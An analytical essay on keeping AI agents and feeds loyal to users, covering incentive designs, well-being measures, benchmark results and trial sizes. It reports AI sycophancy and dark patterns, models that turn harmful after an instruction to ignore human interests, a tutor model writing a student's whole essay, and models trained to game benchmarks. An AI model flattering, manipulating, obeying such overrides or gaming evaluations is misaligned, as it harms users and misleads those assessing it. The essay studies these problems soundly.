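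Many people don't want to hand bargaining over to an AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which 243 people bargained in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each of three games. An adviser recommended moves, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate acted for the player. The adviser was preferred by 44 per cent and the delegate by 19 per cent, yet only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The same model powered all three, so the delegate did better because nobody filtered its decisions.

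### A duty of loyalty

People need some assurance about whom an agent serves before they let it act without checking its decisions. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents as "our faithful representatives". Krier calls such an agent a "fiduciary extension of yourself". A fiduciary is someone legally required to act for another person's benefit, such as a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. The trustee can't invest the money in his brother's failing shop and generally can't take a secret commission on what he buys with it.

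AI agents today may serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers alongside those of their users. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call these other parties "shadow principals". A duty of loyalty would require the provider to put the user first.

A duty of loyalty would reward sellers for offering users better deals rather than for paying commissions. Suppose an agent is choosing between two hotels. The Grand is worth $30 more to the user than it costs, and the Plaza only $20 more, but the Plaza offers the agent's provider a $15 commission. A disloyal agent books the Plaza. If the agent had a duty of loyalty, the commission wouldn't affect the booking, and the Plaza would do better to cut its price by $11. That would cost the Plaza less than the commission and make it the best choice for the user.

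The provider, though, has to replace the lost commission. If it charges users, some won't be able to pay, so a strict duty might provide loyal agents only to those who can afford them. A milder rule could allow commissions if the agent discloses them, but the user would then have to work out how far to trust its advice, which is hard for someone who hired an agent because she couldn't judge the hotels herself.

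A breach would also be hard to prove. The Anthropic employees didn't notice that they had worse agents, and a user is no more likely to notice that her agent passed over a hotel. A regulator could look for a pattern in thousands of bookings if providers had to keep records. Krier relies more on competition and expects users to identify disloyal agents quickly and abandon them. That seems optimistic when people can't tell a good deal from a bad one and may lose years of stored memory by switching.

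Loyalty doesn't make an agent competent, either. Haiku wasn't working for anyone else when it sold the bike for $38.

Designers also have to decide whether an agent should serve a person's wishes or her interests. A trustee can often act without asking, while a doctor who knows what is best for a patient usually still needs her consent. Requiring consent respects people more, but an agent that asked permission for every move would lose much of the advantage that delegates had in the bargaining experiment. A sensible compromise would let the user decide in advance which decisions the agent can make alone, with stricter rules for large or irreversible ones.

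Edelman and colleagues want agents to go further and act as stewards of a person's values. The agent would meet her immediate goals without undermining the other things she cares about, and would keep a record of her values that she could inspect and dispute. They list as an open question how to tell real help with a moral decision from subtle manipulation, a question that a court would also have to answer to enforce a duty of loyalty.

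### Taxes, caps and bans

A perfectly loyal agent may still harm bystanders, so somebody has to represent them. One way to do this is a corrective tax, which charges a seller for the harm its product does to others. Edelman and colleagues suggest higher taxes on activities that work against people's wellbeing, such as selling addictive products. The public's values would shape the tax through the decision about what counts as harm.

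Suppose a companion app earns 3 cents when it makes a user feel guilty for leaving and 1 cent when it simply says goodbye. A tax of 4 cents on each guilt-inducing goodbye would make the polite one more profitable. But the tax office would have to recognise the guilt-inducing messages, and the company could keep rewording them. Taxes therefore work best on things that are easy to measure, such as electricity. To tax manipulation, the state would need something like the intermediary's assessor, which companies would also try to game.

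The Meaning Alignment Institute objects that regulation and redistribution give more power to the state and leave the market's incentives unchanged. One of its readers replied that well-designed redistribution does change incentives, because it can make harmful activities expensive and subsidise useful ones. The reader is right, though the state still needs the power to collect the money.

Krier objects that taxes are imprecise. A sugar tax charges people whose diets cost the health system nothing, and it takes a larger share of a poor person's income. He proposes that a health insurer's AI agent look at what a customer eats and offer her a discount if she lets her own agent discourage sugary purchases. This would be more precise, but the insurer would have to know what she eats, and people who badly need the discount would be less free to refuse.

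O'Neill and colleagues, who belong to the post-growth movement, which wants rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth, prefer firmer limits. They propose caps on resources such as the energy that data centres use. Unlike a tax, a cap limits total use no matter how much buyers are willing to pay. In the market for computing time, a cap that halved the supply to 95 units would double the price to 2. Each pupil would get 5 units and the investor 50. The cap would halve the fumes, but tutoring's share of the machines' time would stay at 47 per cent.

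The state could change that by sharing out the proceeds. If it took half of all spending on computing and divided it equally among the ten people, and they spent that money on computing too, each would receive an extra 19. The price would settle at 4. Each pupil would buy 7.25 units and the investor 29.75, so tutoring's share would rise to 69 per cent.

Besides caps, O'Neill and colleagues want companies to replace optimising with "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one goal to an extreme. This would prevent some of the damage that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes, since a feed required to keep 40 posts from friends couldn't replace them all with gripping ones. But satisficing protects only what somebody has thought to set a standard for.

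They would also turn the leading AI laboratories into non-profits under collective ownership, or bring AI development under national or international control. They prefer specialised tools to agents that decide on people's behalf, so they would reject most of what Krier hopes for. Their plan addresses deeper causes of the problem than any other design here, but it is also the least tested. A non-profit can still pursue users and influence, and a country that adopted the plan alone might end up using AI built by less cautious countries.

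Bans are cruder than taxes but have an advantage when no payment should make a harm acceptable. Krier accepts that releasing a deadly pathogen is such a harm, and he leaves these cases to the state. A ban can also free people from a trap like the one TikTok users are in, but it takes the product away from those who like it.

### Letting users choose the ranking

A less restrictive rule would leave feeds legal but let users decide how to rank them. The European Union's Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. A broader rule could open feeds to rankings that outsiders design, such as the one Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested, which users adjust with sliders for caring and tradition. The platform would still sell the ads but couldn't rely on its own ranking to hold people's attention.

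It is unclear whether this would cost platforms much revenue, since Stray and colleagues' rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had become so infuriating that people welcomed the relief. X's gains would not offset Facebook's losses, because they are separate companies. Somebody also has to pay for a language model to score every post, and an outside ranking service funded by advertising would have the same incentives as the platforms.

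Users would need to know what they were choosing. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment with two alternatives to engagement ranking. A "bridging" algorithm brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, while an "intelligence" algorithm made people's factual judgements more accurate. Users who want both have to decide which matters more. The company still makes a decision about values when it sets the default for people who never open the settings.

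### Which failures each design repairs

| Design | Buyers who can't judge quality | Harm to other people | Greater weight for richer people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market intermediaries | Helps, if suppliers can't game the assessor | Helps only within the pool | Untouched |
| Bargaining agents | Helps those with good agents | Helps, if the people harmed hold the right | Untouched, and worse if the rich have better agents |
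| Duty of loyalty | Reduces steering | Untouched | Untouched |
| Taxes and caps | Mostly untouched | Helps, if the harm is measurable | Untouched, unless the state shares out the proceeds |
| Bans | Removes the worst products | Removes the worst harms | Nobody can buy an exemption, but the rest of the market is unchanged |
| User-chosen rankings | Helps users who know what they want | Mostly untouched | Little effect on the choice of ranking, if it is free |

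Most of these designs leave wealth weighting in place because they change what people's money buys, not how much money they have. If the nine pupils formed a pool, they might get much better tutors, but they would still have 90 to spend against the investor's 100. The Meaning Alignment Institute's pilot avoided this problem by giving its AI grant money to spend, but an ordinary intermediary couldn't rely on grants.

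Incomes change only when someone redistributes money or buying power. O'Neill and colleagues would use progressive taxes and a maximum income. Krier also allows for some redistribution, including a basic allowance of computing credits that people could spend as they liked.

He also suggests keeping some decisions out of the market. Agents would bargain over money on commercial matters but cast equal votes on a community's values. His own example shows that the two kinds of decision are hard to separate. He lists a neighbourhood's character among the things that need equal votes, but then describes a developer who can put up an ugly building if he pays the residents enough.

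## How to tell whose values a system serves

Nearly all of these designs need somebody to measure whether people are better off. An intermediary needs that measurement to pay by results, and a state needs it to tax a harm. There are several ways to measure how well a product serves people, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product.

### Seven measures

The woman who talks to a chatbot every night would look like a success by some measures and a failure by others.

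| Measure | What it captures | How a provider could raise it without helping her |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | How much she uses the chatbot | End each answer with a question she will want to reply to |
| Immediate ratings | Whether she likes an answer as she reads it | Agree with her |
| Willingness to pay | What she would give up for it, given her income | Make leaving worse, for example by keeping her stored memories |
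| Later regret | Whether she is glad, weeks later, that she spent the time | Survey only people who still subscribe |
| Judgement on reflection | Whether she would uphold her choice after informed thought | Choose what information she gets to think about |
| Well-being scales | How her life is going overall, such as how often she feels cheerful or lonely | Turn away unhappy customers |
| Effects on non-users | What happens to her friends and to strangers | Leave out the people most likely to suffer |

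Engagement and ratings cost almost nothing to collect and arrive within seconds, so companies use them. The slower measures are closer to what matters, but they are noisier, because a new job or a broken leg affects a user's well-being more than a chatbot does. They also miss some harms, since a user who still believes a falsehood the chatbot told her has no reason to regret it yet. Willingness to pay depends on the question, since the TikTok users who wanted money to quit alone would have paid to have everyone quit.

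Companies rarely measure how their AI systems affect non-users. In experiments, people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers more highly than those of a franker chatbot, but the ratings didn't include the view of the person who was owed the apology.

A company could use a slow measure to interpret the fast ones. Milli and colleagues used clicks on "See less often" as their "anchor", the signal whose relation to value they assumed. A designer who instead used tweets that people regretted a week later could get a different ranking. The choice of anchor therefore partly determines what "value" means in the model.

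### Why the data need a theory of well-being

Combining several measures doesn't avoid this choice, because somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose assistant A raises its users' cheerfulness by 4 points and lowers their learning by 2, while assistant B raises cheerfulness by 1 and learning by 2. If the two measures count equally, B has the higher average, 1.5 to 1. If cheerfulness counts three times as much as learning, A has the higher weighted average, 2.5 to 1.25. More data about A and B won't show which weights are right.

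Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is feeling good, and desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. If a woman is cheerful, wants nothing but her chatbot and has lost touch with everyone, a hedonist and a desire theorist would probably say she is doing well. An objective-list theorist would say she is missing something important.

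Psychologists' models of well-being differ in similar ways. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) draw on one theory that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships, and on another that adds health, purpose and financial stability. The researchers doubt that a definitive list is possible, so their test of chatbots reports many separate scores and lets readers decide which matter most.

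Judging a product often requires no theory of well-being. If it makes people lonelier, poorer and less capable, and they regret using it, it is bad on any of these views. Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking applies here too, since people who disagree about what well-being is can still agree that one assistant is worse than another on every measure. The theory matters when the measures conflict, as when the feed that added news reduced political hostility but left people less satisfied.

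### What tests of assistants have found

Studying people's lives takes months, so most researchers study what assistants write. They send prepared prompts to an assistant and count how often its answers show a particular behaviour.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for dark patterns, design tricks that lead people to act against their own intentions. It used 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour, such as favouring the company's own products or posing as a friend to keep the user coming back. The bad behaviour appeared in 48 per cent of conversations overall, ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, and one of the six categories, willingness to help with harmful requests, has little to do with manipulating the user.

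Sycophancy appeared in only 13 per cent of the DarkBench conversations, but that test measured dishonesty that reinforces a user's opinions. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition and found much more. Its test, ELEPHANT, measures how often models protect a user's self-image when the user needs criticism or firm advice. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One person had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The forum judged this wrong, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, eight models approved of 42 per cent of the behaviour that the forum had condemned. The paper also found that the comparisons developers use to train models tend to reward sycophantic answers.

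Most such studies reach the models through an API, a channel that lets software send prompts directly to a model. Ordinary people use an app, where the company adds its own instructions and features. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran an adapted version of ELEPHANT both ways on newer models and collected 57,000 responses. Averaged over four kinds of social sycophancy, the rates were:

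| Model | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

In an earlier review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96 per cent relied mainly on APIs, so the published results may understate how sycophantic the apps the public uses are. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their apps to be warm, but they couldn't identify the cause from the experiment. They also accept that some of what the test counts as sycophancy may be ordinary politeness or empathy.

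That objection is weaker for one part of the test, which presents the same dispute from each side in turn and asks only who was at fault. A model that clears both people is probably siding with whoever is asking. DeepSeek cleared both in 82 per cent of disputes through the API and 43 per cent in the app. A sincere judgment that nobody was to blame wouldn't explain that difference.

HumaneBench, from the Silicon Valley collective Building Humane Technology, tests whether a model keeps protecting users after being told not to. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. ForkLog reported that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67 per cent turned harmful after a simple instruction to ignore human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1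 kept behaving acceptably. These results bear on whose values a system serves, because an operator that wanted more engagement could write that instruction.

ImpactBench combines criteria from HumaneBench and 25 other sources into 809 behaviours. For each behaviour, a language model plays a teenager or an adult in six conversations with the model being tested and keeps pushing it towards the wrong response. Testing ten recent models took 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7 per cent of the time but avoided the harmful ones only 53.1 per cent of the time. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in 16.3 per cent of tests. In one conversation, a model asked a student for his ideas at first but eventually wrote his whole essay.

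MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that in emotional conversations, the models avoided inviting the user to continue only 1.7 per cent of the time. This may mean that chatbots persistently press users to keep talking, or that the test counts a polite offer of further help as a harm. MIT Media Lab says several definitions are still under review.

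### How good the grading is

Language models do most of the grading in these tests. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o and had three people label 750 of the same examples. Its labels matched the majority's more than 83 per cent of the time on every behaviour. Kran and colleagues used three models as graders and found signs of bias in one, Google's Gemini, which rated Gemini models as less inclined to promote their maker than the other two graders did.

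For ImpactBench, the majority verdict of outside experts matched the automated grader's in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. Two graders who each said yes half the time would agree in 50 per cent of cases by chance, so this result is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. But the experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 behaviours, and on some of these they barely agreed with one another, which left no settled answer for even a better grader to match.

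Errors of this size can seriously distort the results. Suppose a model manipulates users in 10 per cent of conversations, and the grader misjudges one in six conversations, whether or not they involve manipulation. In every 100 conversations, the grader will catch about 8 of the 10 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 15 of the other 90, so the published rate will be about 23 per cent. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the grader makes the same mistakes about each model.

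Test names can also mislead. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers often report sycophancy without defining it systematically. Klem and Peters note that one test ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model, while another, ELEPHANT, ranked it the least. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks, about a fifth of which lacked a definition of what they were meant to measure.

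Even a perfectly graded test would only describe the text a model produces. MIT Media Lab concedes that a model can pass a test of support for people's agency without making anyone more autonomous. To learn whether a model makes people more autonomous, researchers have to study the people who use it.

### An evaluation in six steps

A convincing study of an assistant would go roughly like this:

1. Ask people what they value before they get the product, since it may change their answers. The woman might say she wants to see her friends every week and sleep better. The researchers also publish the list of outcomes they will measure, so that nobody can pick the flattering ones afterwards.
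2. Assign people at random to versions of the assistant that pursue different objectives. One might learn from thumbs-up ratings and another from whether users are glad a month later that they had the conversation. A further group gets no assistant, which the four-week ChatGPT trial lacked.
3. Follow everyone for months, including those who stop using the assistant. People who quit because it was harming them are exactly the ones a survey of current users would miss.
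4. Survey non-users. This requires assigning whole campuses or groups of friends to a version, because otherwise everybody's friends would be exposed to a mixture.
5. Report the results by income and by group. If four-fifths of users gain 0.05 standard deviations and the rest lose 0.10, the average is a gain of 0.02, which conceals the losers.
6. Let outsiders check the data and confirm what each version learned from. A commentary from Georgetown Law objects to OpenAI's practice of publishing occasional snapshots "based on self-selected metrics", and asks for consistent measures over time.

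Such a study is most informative when neither version does better on every measure. Suppose the version trained on ratings earns more, but the one trained on later judgements leaves people closer to what they said they wanted. If the company knows this and still releases the more profitable version, it is putting revenue first. If one version does better on both measures, releasing it doesn't show which the company cares about more.

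### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1 - r^2)}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between people's scores before and after the study. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent if there is no effect, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the effect at 80 per cent if it is real.

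The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect on polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small takes about 17,400 people in each group if researchers measure polarisation only at the end. If they also measure it at the start and the two scores correlate at 0.8, the starting score accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in final scores. The remaining 36 per cent is noise, so they need only about 6,300 people in each group.

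Several of the six steps increase the required sample size again. Only about 40 per cent of the Challenge's participants completed the last survey, and at that rate researchers would have to recruit nearly 16,000 people per group to finish with 6,300. To detect a difference of 0.03 between the effects on the richer and poorer halves of the sample, they would need four times as many finishers, about 25,000 per group. Measuring non-users also takes a larger sample. If researchers survey 200 students on each campus, and campuses account for just 1 per cent of the remaining variation, they would need roughly three times 6,300 students per group, from about 94 campuses.

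Even an effect of 0.03 can matter when a system has many users. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 5 per cent of people score low enough to worry a doctor. Lowering everyone's score by 0.03 standard deviations would raise that share to about 5.3 per cent, which is almost 3 million more people among ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users.

OpenAI could fill two groups of 6,300 with about one in every 70,000 of its users. It could also train the versions and measure their use without asking anyone to install anything. Outside researchers would have to recruit and pay thousands of strangers, and they can't retrain ChatGPT. They could build their own assistant through an API, but Klem and Peters' results suggest it might behave differently from the app. Outsiders were able to rearrange a platform's feeds with a browser extension, but they have no equally good method for assistants.

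Universities can still look for large harms. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes only about 140 people per group with a good baseline measure, so a small trial that finds nothing is useful evidence against large harms. Ruling out small, widespread effects requires making the providers cooperate. A law could require the largest ones to run the trial while independent researchers choose the outcomes and publish the results. Without such a requirement, the companies best able to detect these harms will also decide whether to disclose them.

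### When the measure decides who gets paid

Under Edelman and Klingefjord's market intermediaries, a provider would earn money by raising the measure, whether or not anyone's life improved.

A provider paid according to how its users rate their lives could earn more by turning unhappy people away. Suppose its users rate their lives at 70 out of 100 on average, and the unhappiest tenth average 40. If the provider turns that tenth away, its average rises to 73.3, though nobody is better off. Paying for the difference in ratings between randomly assigned groups prevents this, because the people the provider would like to avoid are about equally common in both.

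Randomising doesn't stop a provider from training its model to pass the test. Kran and colleagues suggest that developers train models against DarkBench to remove dark patterns. That may improve the models, but a developer that did this could no longer use its DarkBench score as independent evidence. ImpactBench has a similar problem, because it publishes its criteria and transcripts so that anyone can check them. A model could learn to ask "Have you talked to a friend about this?" in every conversation without making its users any less lonely.

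One safeguard is to wait until a provider has done its work, then choose at random the measure that determines its payment. Suppose gaming a measure costs the provider $1 million and brings in $3 million if that measure is used. A provider that knows which measure will be used makes $2 million by gaming it. If the assessor picks one of five at random afterwards, gaming any one of them brings in $600,000 on average, for an average loss of $400,000. An improvement that really helps people should raise all five measures, so the provider would be paid for it whichever one the assessor picks.

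This fails if a single trick works on every measure. Flattery could raise ratings, reported satisfaction and cheerfulness together, so the assessor should include some measures the assistant can't easily influence, such as whether the woman's friends say they see more of her. The assessor could also hold back part of the payment for a year, so that some of the effect of flattery wears off. Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests keeping the bonus small too, because a large reward for what the assessor can measure draws effort away from everything else.

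Paying providers by one official scale would also push them all towards the same idea of a good life. The assessor could instead judge each person's progress by the values she stated at the start, which would allow for differences between people. But providers would then prefer customers with easy goals, and an assistant that talks to someone every day could persuade her to want less. Somebody other than the provider would have to record her goals and ask her about any later changes without the assistant present.
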